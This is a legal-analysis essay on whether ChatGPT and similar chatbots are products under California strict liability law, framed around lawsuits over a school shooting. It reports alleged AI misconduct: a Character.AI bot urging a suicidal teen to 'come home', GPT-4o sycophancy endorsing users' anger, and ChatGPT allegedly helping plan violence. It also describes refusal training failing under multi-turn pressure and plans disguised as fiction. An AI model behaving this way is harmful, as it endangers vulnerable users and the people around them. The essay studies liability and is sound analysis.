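Unlike Carneal's games, however, ChatGPT can answer users, retain what they tell it and adapt to their mood. The concern in *Winter* that liability would deter authors from publishing also applies less obviously to a program with no opinions of its own to publish. Still, OpenAI could respond to strict liability by making ChatGPT refuse many harmless questions, which would deprive users of information.

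### Social media and the question of features

Courts had to revisit this area when families began to sue social media companies. In the federal litigation, parents and young people brought hundreds of cases against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. The plaintiffs argued that each platform as a whole was a product, while the companies argued that their platforms were services.

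Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted neither position in her November 2023 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, issued in the Northern District of California, where the Tumbler Ridge suits are pending. She considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether the feature resembled tangible personal property in how people used it or was closer to ideas and expression. Under this test, weak parental controls and age checks could be product defects, as could missing tools for limiting screen time and needlessly difficult account deletion. Parental controls, for example, work roughly like a childproof cap on a bottle of pills. Each of these faults can be described without mentioning what any post says.

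A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court had reached the opposite conclusion in parallel cases against the same companies, on much the same facts. She dismissed the product liability claims because she considered law made for tangible goods a poor fit for platforms that give every user a different experience, but she let a negligence claim proceed.

In March 2026, in the first of Kuhl's cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. She won without a product claim, because Kuhl had already removed it. The verdict is therefore encouraging for the Tumbler Ridge families' negligence claim, but it is not evidence that a judge or jury would call ChatGPT a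 product.

Meta then reached a large settlement with state attorneys general in August. Settlements don't produce legal rulings, but they can encourage more lawsuits. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resembled those Meta had just settled.

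The feature-by-feature method has not always helped plaintiffs. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, three individuals and a foundation sued TikTok and YouTube in the Northern District of California. According to the law firm Dechert, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the product claims in February 2025 because the plaintiffs had not clearly identified a product or a design defect, and because the companies' processes for moderating content fell outside product liability law. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, but the court dismissed that version too in its *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*.

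The rulings by DeMarchi and Gonzalez Rogers can be reconciled, because a button for reporting a video is part of an app, while a company's decision about whether the video breaks its rules is more like a service. *Bogard* could still hurt the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because several of their complaints are about how OpenAI polices its users. Neither judge's ruling binds Corley, who sits in the same court.

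### The Character.AI case

*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) notes that courts are now applying to AI the terms they previously applied to social media, such as "product", "defect" and "design choices". The most important example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida.

Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI-generated characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide less than a year after he began using the app. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, Garcia alleges that the program held sexual conversations with Sewell and told him it loved him, although it had information that he was 14. When he described his depression and suicidal thoughts, it allegedly told him to "come home" and did not suggest that he get help.

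The company behind Character.AI argued that its chatbot was not a product because it is software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. She held that Character.AI was a product so long as the alleged defect came from the app's design and not from ideas or expression within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025).

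Garcia complained that the app failed to confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. Conway treated these as complaints about the app's design, unlike complaints about the characters' words. Conway still considered those words, because Garcia alleged that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design faults. A plaintiff may therefore be able to describe what a chatbot wrote as the way the injury happened, as long as the defect itself is something other than those words.

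The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs badly need this reasoning, but it has no obvious limit. Every harmful sentence a chatbot produces depends on some choice about its training or software. If that were enough, a plaintiff could turn any complaint about content into a complaint about design, and Conway's distinction would exclude nothing. A court that follows her will probably have to require the plaintiff to identify a specific feature and give a reason to think it mattered.

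Conway's ruling in *Garcia* covered only some complaints about an app, but some lawyers have read more into it. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the decision "a complete game-changer" and describes Conway as treating the company's language model as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the social-media analysis to AI systems, though one trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case is only evidence of such a trend.

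No higher court reviewed the decision. In July 2025, Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. The case later settled in a package of agreements covering four states, the commentator scenarica writes in *The Warning Label*. Corley may find *Garcia* persuasive but does not have to follow it. The ruling concerned a different app and applied Florida law.

### The cases against OpenAI and Google

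No ruling reported by 6 December 2026 decides whether ChatGPT is a product. The question is open in several courts, and the companies have begun to argue it.

OpenAI has stated its position most clearly in Florida, where it faces three federal suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's argument that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one". Those suits also concern victims of a shooting, so they resemble the Tumbler Ridge cases more closely than *Garcia* does, and a decision in them would attract attention in San Francisco.

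Google has made a narrower argument in San Jose, where a father is suing over his son's suicide. It contends that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). A jury judging a ladder can examine the model of ladder that fell, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow, so Google can say the jury has no fixed thing to judge. Experts can still measure a chatbot's tendency across thousands of answers, even if they cannot predict any single one.

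Other cases have moved slowly. In San Francisco Superior Court, Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing a coordinated group of suits that allege ChatGPT guided people to suicide or self-harm. In August 2026 he was still approving the lawyers who would lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In December 2025 McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* called the theories in one of the ChatGPT suicide cases, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, "untested", and a year later that description still fits the product question.

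A federal judge could rule on this question first. *Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same court as Corley, refused to pause the case while a state court dealt with the killing. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything before him. Both cases include strict liability claims. Seeborg's order allows him to decide those claims without waiting for the state court, but it concerned timing and does not show what he thinks of them.

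### Four parts of ChatGPT

If Corley follows Gonzalez Rogers and Conway, she will consider whether each feature the families complain about counts as a product, and the answer may differ between features. She will not have to decide whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product.

**Default memory** looks like product design. It is a setting, and a judge can describe its alleged fault without mentioning any idea ChatGPT expressed, much as Gonzalez Rogers could with tools for limiting screen time. OpenAI's best reply is that a stored detail affects a user only when it changes what the model writes, so the alleged injury still comes through words. Under Conway's reasoning, that would not necessarily defeat the claim.

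**The account system** is at least as strong a candidate. Software that checks whether a new customer has been banned before works like a lock, and age checks and account deletion have already passed the test in the social-media litigation. But much depends on how the plaintiffs word the complaint. They are describing a feature if they say that the registration software lacked a reasonable check. If they instead say that OpenAI should have noticed Van Rootselaar and banned her again, they are describing a moderation team's decision, and *Bogard* weighs against that claim.

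A general refusal rule is much harder to classify. The families want ChatGPT to stop when a conversation turns to planning violence, which resembles a power saw's guard that works whatever the user is building. Conway treated a similar complaint from Garcia, that users could not exclude indecent content, as a complaint about design. But unlike a saw guard, a refusal rule responds to meaning, so somebody has to decide which subjects are off limits and when a murder story becomes a murder plan. Newspaper editors make decisions of this kind, and courts regard them as expression.

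The plaintiffs would do best to base this claim as much as possible on how ChatGPT functions. An allegation that it had no reliable way to end a conversation, regardless of subject, resembles a claim that a product lacks a necessary part, whereas an allegation that OpenAI's policy on violent fiction was too permissive resembles criticism of an editor's judgment. The April complaints contain material for both, including a comparison with copyright that is largely about the priority OpenAI gave to different subjects.

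**The wording of one answer** is the part that most resembles the mushroom guide. If the logs contain a sentence in which ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar, and the families argue that this sentence was the defect, they are asking for strict liability for words. *Winter* and *James* weigh against this, and even *Garcia* offers no direct support. The families can still use the sentence as evidence of a defect in GPT-4o, just as crash records can help to show that a car's brakes are defective. One encouraging reply proves little about the model, but several hundred, given to many users over months, would suggest a tendency that came from training.

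Sycophancy probably falls between the refusal rule and the single answer. It appears in what the model writes, but it carries no particular message, since a sycophantic model agrees with users whether they oppose violence or plan it. It is therefore easier to treat as a property of the machine than an opinion would be. OpenAI has also publicly explained how a change in training made GPT-4o more sycophantic, much as an engineer would explain a faulty part.

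The families' claims are harder to make because the features easiest to call products, such as the registration form, have the least to do with the violence. Any encouragement would be in ChatGPT's replies, which are the least like a product. The plaintiffs therefore have a reason to focus their case on ChatGPT's general tendencies and safeguards, which are arguably part of its design and close enough to the violence to matter.

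### A product that stays with its maker

Traditionally, a product must have been defective when it left the manufacturer's control. Otherwise, the maker of a sound ladder could be liable after a customer sawed through a rung. The plaintiffs in *M.G. v. Altman* therefore plead in paragraph 138 that ChatGPT left OpenAI's control.

GPT-4o does not literally leave OpenAI, because it runs on servers that the company owns or rents. A user's phone sends text to those servers and receives text back. Only the app, which the user downloads, and the answers leave OpenAI. Neither is an easy choice for the plaintiffs, because the app contains hardly any of the alleged defects and the answers are the part most like a book.

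The plaintiffs have a better argument in older cases about goods that people use without buying. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), the California Supreme Court applied strict liability to a company that had leased out a truck with a defective ladder. The same year, in *Garcia v. Halsett*, a California appeals court applied it to the owner of a launderette where a washing machine had injured a customer. ChatGPT is in some ways like that machine, since the public operates it while the owner keeps possession of it.

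OpenAI could answer with *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), in which a passenger was hurt on a river raft. A California appeals court refused to hold the rafting company strictly liable for the raft's design, because the passenger had paid for a trip and the raft was equipment the company used to provide it. On this view, a court should ask what the customer mainly wanted, and most ChatGPT users want answers rather than the model itself. But the rafting company's guides ran the trip, and the company had not designed a raft for the mass market, whereas OpenAI designed GPT-4o and nobody on its staff takes part in an ordinary conversation.

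The traditional rule exists to protect manufacturers from blame for changes that other people make, and this purpose also supports the families' case. Users can give ChatGPT instructions, but they cannot alter the model on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI needs that protection less than a ladder company does. It would be odd if a manufacturer could avoid product liability by keeping more control over its product.

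A more practical problem is that ChatGPT keeps changing. OpenAI revised GPT-4o repeatedly and made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, though it soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Van Rootselaar opened her second account after June 2025, so some of her later conversations may have been with a model that the April complaints do not name as the defective product. The plaintiffs will need the logs, and probably OpenAI's internal records, to match each important conversation to a version.

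That is laborious, but a version can still be a product. Car makers also change their designs, and courts look at the model that crashed. The comparison weakens only if the harm built up over months across several versions, as the families' account of memory and dependence suggests it could. A jury would then have to consider a series of designs, or treat ChatGPT as one continuous product whose parts OpenAI kept replacing.

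### Settling the question by statute

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, largely settles this question there by defining software as a product. According to its introductory text, this includes AI systems and applies whether customers store the software on a device or use it through the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that companies put on the market after that date. They do not apply to GPT-4o's answers to Van Rootselaar, both because of that date and because the shooting happened in Canada.

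Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls a product after releasing it, for instance through updates, can be liable for defects that appear later. A court assessing a product may also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. These provisions fit a hosted chatbot much better than the American rule about products that leave the factory.

Even so, the EU kept a version of the distinction in *Winter*. Information is not a product under the directive, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book or a media file. It settles the arguments about tangibility and services but leaves much of the argument about ideas unresolved. A European court could easily hold that ChatGPT is a product and still have to decide whether a dangerous answer was a fault in the software or merely bad information.

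US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers, so courts would have a definition to apply instead of having to guess how state law treats AI. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January if the current Congress doesn't pass it before then. Corley therefore has to apply the common law, and the most relevant appeals court decision still concerns a book on mushrooms.

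## The two tests for a defective design

Even if some part of ChatGPT is a product, the families still have to show that its design was defective. California law has two tests for this, and the families need to meet only one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives.

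The consumer-expectations test is more attractive to the families because OpenAI could not defend itself under it with evidence of ChatGPT's benefits. But a judge may well decide that the test does not suit most of their allegations, so they will probably have to rely mainly on the risk-benefit test. That test also has an advantage for the families, because OpenAI would carry much of the burden of proof.

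### A loader on a slope

Both tests come from a lawsuit over an accident on a building site in Santa Cruz in 1970. Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, when the load seemed to tip. His co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber struck him as he scrambled away. Barker blamed the loader's narrow base and its lack of stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer replied that nobody should have used the loader on such steep ground, and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape.

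The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court reversed. The trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, Tobriner (1978) objected for the court that this instruction could protect a manufacturer whenever its product was no more dangerous than people expected. The instruction also left out uses the manufacturer did not intend but could foresee.

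Tobriner treated consumer expectations as a minimum. A company that puts a product on sale implies that the product will do its job safely, so a product that is less safe than ordinary consumers expect is defective. A product that meets their expectations can still be defective, because consumers often don't know how safe it could have been. He cited an earlier case in which a jury could find a power mower defective because of an unguarded hole, even though anyone could see the hole.

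The mower example is relevant to ChatGPT because OpenAI could argue that, after several years of news about chatbots and suicide, no sensible person assumes a chatbot is safe in a long, dark conversation. If jurors agreed, the families would lose under the consumer-expectations test, but OpenAI would still have to defend the design under the risk-benefit test.

### What the jury would have to find

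California judges usually explain these tests to jurors with standard instructions known as CACI. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), which covers consumer expectations, a plaintiff must prove four things:

1. The defendant made, distributed or sold the product.
2. The product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when someone used or misused it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
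3. The plaintiff suffered harm.
4. The product's failure to perform safely was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

The companion instruction, CACI 1204, covers the risk-benefit test, which does not require the plaintiff to prove what consumers expect. According to the law-firm guide *CACI 1204 Risk-Benefit Test*, she has to show that the product's use was reasonably foreseeable and that the design was a substantial cause of her harm. The manufacturer may then have to justify the design.

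The words "or misused" help the families. OpenAI forbids people to use ChatGPT to plan violence, but a ban does not make the misuse unforeseeable, and OpenAI's published rules discuss it. According to the Judicial Council's notes, misuse defeats a strict liability claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a manufacturer owes, because the jury may assign part of the fault to the person who misused the product. Here that person committed murder, so her share could be very large.

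A jury can receive both instructions in the same case. The tests are alternatives, and passing one is no defence to failing the other.

### When jurors can rely on everyday experience

In January 1984 a skidding Datsun hit Terri Soule's Camaro near its left front wheel. The wheel broke loose and smashed into the floor under her feet, breaking both her ankles. She said a bad weld and the design of the car's frame had made her injuries worse. General Motors said the force of the crash alone would have broken her ankles. Experts in metallurgy, biomechanics and crash testing argued at length about the cause, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

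Baxter (1994), in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, held for the California Supreme Court that the trial judge should not have let the jury consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision. The mistake was harmless, so Soule kept her award. A jury could still call a car defective "without any further proof" if it exploded while idling at a traffic light, since ordinary drivers know that should not happen.

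Jurors may therefore rely on consumer expectations only where they can judge the minimum level of safety from everyday experience. Otherwise they must weigh risks and benefits, usually with help from experts. The judge first decides whether ordinary consumers could have formed expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances of the accident. If they clearly could not, the judge does not give the jury the consumer-expectations instruction.

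The consumer-expectations test can apply even to complex products. Some California courts have applied it to airbags because people know roughly what airbags are for, even though few know how they work. Experts may explain how an injury happened, but they generally may not tell jurors what consumers expect, since the test depends on jurors already knowing that.

Under the consumer-expectations test, OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations would carry little weight, because what its researchers knew about GPT-4o would not help to show what ordinary users expected of it. Baxter held that a manufacturer may not answer a consumer-expectations claim with expert evidence of its design's benefits, so OpenAI could not defend itself by calling novelists and historians to explain why they need a chatbot that will discuss killing.

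### What people expect of a chatbot

Whether ordinary users have settled expectations of how a chatbot handles violent talk probably depends on the kind of conversation.

Most people would presumably expect ChatGPT not to help someone who has announced a plan to shoot schoolchildren, and jurors would not need expert testimony to know that. It is much less clear what people expect when a user spends months on violent fantasies without announcing a plan. Some might expect the chatbot to refuse, others to change the subject, suggest a doctor or carry on with the story. Many have probably never thought about it. They may also have seen ChatGPT refuse a harmless request one day and accept a similar one the next.

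A 2026 California Court of Appeal decision, *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc*, makes the families' position harder. Mallory Harcourt had left her key fob in a Tesla she had bought four days earlier. Her son, aged two and a half, climbed in and drove the car into her, pinning her against a wall. The car had no start button, so he only had to press the brake, shift into drive and press the accelerator.

Harcourt argued that Americans expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car. The judges said this might be true but wasn't enough, since almost every injury from a product is unexpected. They saw no common understanding of how cars should guard against toddlers, and thought the accident too unusual to create one. Harcourt lost the whole case because she had given up the risk-benefit test before trial, although the trial judge had remarked that she might be right that the car was defective.

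OpenAI can use this ruling to argue that a mass shooting is a far rarer result of a conversation with ChatGPT than a good or dull exchange or a wrong answer. It can also argue that its user, unlike the child who started the car, was not a toddler. Harcourt's lawyer conceded that the consumer-expectations test would not have applied if a young teenager had started the car, which suggests that shared expectations weaken as the misuse becomes more deliberate.

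The families' best answer is to compare a chatbot's refusals to a familiar safety device. California courts have accepted the consumer-expectations test where a product lacked such a device. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a city bus turned sharply and threw a passenger to the floor because she had no bar within reach. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could judge the need for a bar themselves. Refusals are now a familiar feature of chatbots, and most users probably understand that they exist partly for safety. Harcourt, by contrast, never testified that she thought of a start button as a safety measure. On this argument, jurors could also judge for themselves whether a chatbot should refuse to help with an announced murder.

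The comparison works best for an outright failure to refuse, and less well for default memory or a flattering tone, because neither of those is a missing safety device.

In *M.G. v. Altman*, the allegations of defect in paragraphs 139 to 142 end with the statement that ChatGPT "worked exactly as designed". A product can work as designed and still be defective under this test, even though courts often apply it to startling malfunctions. Baxter's exploding car is defective even if the explosion follows directly from its design. The families need a specific failure that jurors can recognise as one. In *Harcourt*, the trial judge dismissed as "broad and sweeping" the complaint that the car had failed to stop a child from driving it. A complaint that ChatGPT failed to stop a killer would have the same weakness.

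### People who never used ChatGPT

Most of the people Van Rootselaar shot had no part in her conversations with ChatGPT. Under settled California law, this does not prevent a strict liability claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a Rambler station wagon veered across the road and hit an oncoming car, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose. The Rambler's driver and the people in the other car sued the manufacturer, and the California Supreme Court allowed both claims.

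The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers if injury to them was foreseeable. A buyer can inspect a car or choose a manufacturer with a better reputation, but someone driving the other way can do neither. The students at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School likewise had no say in which chatbot Van Rootselaar used or which safeguards it had.

*Elmore* establishes that a bystander may sue over a defective product, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's design caused the shooting, which the families must prove separately. In *Elmore*, the defective Rambler itself hit the victims, whereas at Tumbler Ridge a person decided to fire a gun.

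The jury has to consider what a reasonable ordinary consumer would expect. Van Rootselaar's own expectations do not count, even if she wanted a chatbot that would go along with her and GPT-4o was one. Strictly speaking, the expectations of the people she shot do not count either. The Judicial Council's notes also quote a 2017 forklift case, *Demara v. Raymond*, in which the court said that a product's users include anyone whose injury was "reasonably foreseeable".

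This probably makes little difference in practice. A driver expects her brakes to protect pedestrians as well as herself, and an ordinary ChatGPT user presumably expects it not to help other users kill people, since she could be one of the victims.

### Making OpenAI justify the design

For allegations that everyday experience cannot settle, the families have the risk-benefit test. Tobriner listed five factors for jurors, and allowed them to consider others:

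- the gravity of the danger that the design poses;
- the likelihood that the danger will occur;
- the feasibility of a safer alternative design;
- the financial cost of an improved design;
- the adverse consequences of an alternative for the product and for consumers.

Many American courts require the plaintiff to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the plaintiff makes an initial showing that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the jurors cannot decide whether they do, the manufacturer loses on that issue.

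Tobriner gave two reasons. The first was that a manufacturer seeking to escape liability for an injury its design caused should have to persuade the jury. The second was that the relevant evidence involves technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That reason applies even more strongly to OpenAI than to the maker of a loader. Barker's experts could examine the machine and measure its base, but the families' experts cannot learn how OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o in training, or which versions it rejected, unless OpenAI produces the records.

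General Motors asked the court to abandon this rule in *Soule*, arguing that it forced manufacturers to prove that no safer design existed. Baxter replied that a manufacturer has to show only that the benefits of its design outweigh the dangers, which it can do even if a safer design was possible. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to prove that GPT-4o was the safest chatbot it could have built.

The burden of proof shifts to OpenAI only after the families make an initial showing on causation, which may be the hardest part of their case. If they do, and California law governs, Judge Corley would have to apply this burden-shifting rule, because federal courts treat the burden of proof as part of the state law that governs a claim.

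Paragraph 142 is more useful here than under the consumer-expectations test, because it presents Van Rootselaar's conversations as evidence about the design. OpenAI cannot defend the design by saying that the product matched the company's plans. Tobriner warned against jury instructions that would allow this defense, since every badly designed product matches its plans.

### The benefits OpenAI could claim

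Tobriner compares the danger with the benefits of "the challenged design", not those of the whole product. Only the benefits that a safer design would reduce count. ChatGPT's usefulness for writing computer code or filling in tax forms does not justify a danger that OpenAI could remove without affecting those uses.

OpenAI's practice of judging violent requests by their context has considerable benefits. Crime writers need to write about murders, history students ask how massacres happened, and researchers and journalists study the perpetrators' propaganda. A chatbot that refused every request about violence would be much less useful to all of them.

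Support for distressed users is a less obvious but possibly more important benefit. A teenager who writes that he wants to hurt his classmates may be frightened by the thought. A flat refusal could end the only conversation in which he has admitted it, whereas a sympathetic reply might lead him to a doctor or a parent. Tobriner discussed a similar trade-off in a case about a car's fuel tank. Moving the tank might have prevented one explosion but created greater danger in more common accidents. OpenAI could make the same argument about a chatbot that refuses too readily. It would need evidence that GPT-4o did help such people, however, because a rule telling the model to be supportive shows only what the company hoped for.

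OpenAI's case for other parts of the design is weaker. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but OpenAI would have to explain why it should also carry violent grievances from one conversation to the next. Habitually agreeing with angry users has hardly any benefit a jury would respect. Warmth may have some, but a chatbot can be warm without endorsing a grudge. OpenAI itself withdrew its most sycophantic update. If the families can show that ordinary GPT-4o encouraged anger as that update did, and that this contributed to the attack, sycophancy is probably the design choice OpenAI would find hardest to justify.

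The gravity of the risk is beyond dispute, since Van Rootselaar killed eight people. The likelihood that any one conversation will lead to a killing is tiny, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Tobriner also allowed jurors to weigh risks and benefits with hindsight.

### Three conversations

The tests are easier to compare on invented conversations. None of the three below comes from Van Rootselaar's logs.

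A novelist asks ChatGPT for a scene in which a student opens fire in a school cafeteria. ChatGPT writes it, with blood and panic but no useful instructions, and the scene goes into a book. Nobody is hurt, so nobody has a claim. Even if an injured person could sue over the scene, both tests would probably favour OpenAI, because ordinary users expect a writing tool to write violent fiction, and the scene has value to the novelist and poses little danger. Her conversation matters mainly because OpenAI can cite it as one of ChatGPT's benefits in a case about another user.

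**The open threat.** A user writes that he will shoot the students at a named school on Friday and asks how to get through its locked doors. ChatGPT tells him, and he carries out the shooting. This is the strongest case for the consumer-expectations test because, as with the car exploding at the traffic light, jurors could recognise the failure without help. OpenAI would cite *Harcourt* and argue that consumers have no shared understanding of how products should respond to determined criminals. That argument seems weak when the user has stated his plan and OpenAI has publicly promised that ChatGPT will refuse to help.

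The families would probably win under the risk-benefit test too, since helping this man benefits no one. But the two tests can give different results. Suppose OpenAI's design refuses such requests 9,999 times in 10,000, and nobody knows how to do better without making the chatbot useless to crime writers. Jurors applying the consumer-expectations test could still find the design defective because of the one answer in front of them. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI could point to the 9,999 refusals and argue that the design's overall benefits outweighed its remaining danger.

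The result would change if ChatGPT refused to discuss the doors but kept talking sympathetically about the man's anger, because it would again be unclear what consumers expect. Some would want it to end the conversation, and others would want it to calm him down. That case belongs under the risk-benefit test, with psychologists as witnesses.

**The disguised plan.** Another user intends a real attack but says he is writing a novel, and his first message is identical to the novelist's. If ChatGPT has no other information, no design can refuse him without also refusing her. The consumer-expectations test fits this case poorly because few people could say how well a chatbot should detect a lie. A judge following *Soule* would probably have the jury apply only the risk-benefit test.

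The result would then depend on what other signs of the man's intent ChatGPT could have detected. He might have asked about the doors of a real school, or whether a method would work outside the story. He might have described his own grievances a week earlier, in a conversation that the memory feature had saved. A better design could have detected such details, and OpenAI would have to show why its design's benefits justified GPT-4o's failure to act on them. If there were no such details, OpenAI should win, because any design that refused him would also have refused an honest writer making the same request.

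The real conversations may not fit any of these patterns. The planning that OpenAI's system allegedly flagged sounds closer to the open threat, and the alleged requests for violent fantasies sound closer to fiction. Van Rootselaar could have moved between the two over thousands of messages, and the families' case would be stronger for some messages than for others.

### Judging the design across all users

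General Motors argued in *Soule* that the consumer-expectations test encourages jurors to focus on one consumer and one accident, even though a design has to serve everyone in every situation. Baxter kept the test but limited it to clear failures. For disputed design choices, the jury must also consider the product's other users.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask ChatGPT for violent scenes and ten of them are planning real attacks. If OpenAI added a filter that stopped nine of the ten but wrongly refused 5 per cent of the innocent users, the filter would turn away about 50,000 innocent people, or more than 5,000 for each dangerous person it stopped.

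Whether the chatbot is defective without the filter depends on the good and harm that refusals would do across all million users. Judged by the worst conversation alone, it would look defective. If a refusal delays a novelist by two minutes and the filter stops some attacks, 50,000 refusals may be justified. If many of the people turned away are distressed and have nobody else to talk to, or if the dangerous users find the same material elsewhere, the filter could do more harm than good. The families' experts and OpenAI's would dispute these numbers, and under *Barker* any missing numbers would hurt OpenAI most.

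However, looking at all users does not necessarily favour OpenAI, because it could also bring in other people harmed by the same design. If GPT-4o encouraged violent anger in thousands of users, the danger would be larger than one shooting, even if only one of them killed anybody. OpenAI holds the best evidence of how often GPT-4o encouraged such anger.

### The Ford Pinto

The plaintiffs compare ChatGPT to the Ford Pinto, probably the most notorious design defect in American law. In the leading case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, another car struck a 1972 Pinto from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger was severely burned. There was evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank was dangerously placed and could have made the car safer for a few dollars. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial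 judge cut to $3.5 million.

Part of the comparison is apt. Ford had built the burned Pinto as planned, and most Pintos were never hit hard enough from behind to catch fire. GPT-4o could similarly have had a danger that was present for every user but visible only in certain conversations. If so, millions of people using it without trouble would not prove that it was safe.

The Pinto case, *Grimshaw*, is weaker legal authority for the consumer-expectations test than it looks. The lawyers had already tried the case on that theory when the California Supreme Court decided *Barker*, two weeks before the case went to the jury. Ford then asked for a risk-benefit instruction, and the trial judge refused. The appeals court upheld the refusal partly because of the timing. It added that the instruction would have hurt Ford by giving the plaintiffs another way to win. Baxter later wrote that the ruling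 depended on its "particular circumstances". Today, a judge might well have the jury decide a dispute over fuel-tank placement under the risk-benefit test.

The Pinto's design was also easier to condemn. Its vulnerable fuel tank gave the driver no advantage over a better-protected one, apart from saving a little money and space. Many people benefit from being able to discuss violence with ChatGPT, but that same feature creates the danger. Another difference is that Van Rootselaar meant to kill, whereas the driver who hit the Pinto did not intend to burn anyone.

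Much of the Pinto's notoriety comes from what Ford knew. Knowledge matters to punitive damages and negligence, but strict liability does not require it. The plaintiffs probably chose the comparison because it suggests that OpenAI saw the danger and sold the product anyway. So far the public evidence against OpenAI is weaker than that against Ford. Ford had crash-tested its cars and seen the fuel systems fail. OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but no published test from before the shooting shows that the company had seen the model encourage someone planning to kill.

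## The safer designs the families propose

In the Pinto case, the safer design was a cheap change to the hardware around a fuel tank. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to describe changes to software and to the work of the people behind it. In paragraphs 131, 141 and 169 of *M.G. v. Altman*, they say OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to:

- refuse firmly once a user had made repeated violent statements;
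- detect dangerous conversations automatically and escalate them;
- end those conversations;
- send them to human reviewers;
- ban a person and not just an email address.

California law doesn't require the plaintiffs to prove that a safer design was feasible, but feasibility, cost and side effects are among the *Barker* factors, so a jury would probably hear a lot about these proposals. They could also shape the remedy. British Columbia wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles ChatGPT conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), and a judge writing that order would almost certainly have to choose among designs like these.

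OpenAI already had automatic detection, human review and bans in June 2025, and it used all three on Van Rootselaar's first account. Its vice president of global policy confirmed their use in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026).

Detection therefore worked at least once, and OpenAI can hardly call it infeasible. The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI should then have called the police, watched more closely for new accounts, or changed what ChatGPT wrote to her. Only the last is plainly a matter of the chatbot's design. O'Leary describes a detector that alerts staff and does not say whether it affected the model's answers in the meantime.

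### How each design would work

To refuse firmly after repeated violent statements, ChatGPT would need a way to track them. OpenAI could train the model on long conversations in which the right reply to the fortieth violent message is a refusal. It could also run a classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into categories, to score each message for violent intent and add up the scores across the whole account. If the total passed a set limit, the software would stop the model from answering on that subject.

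The classifier is probably the more robust option. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) cites research in which safety training mainly shaped the opening words of a model's reply and failed under pressure over several turns. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, also describes refusal-based safety as potentially shallow and brittle. Users can fool classifiers too, but a running score doesn't weaken as a conversation gets longer.

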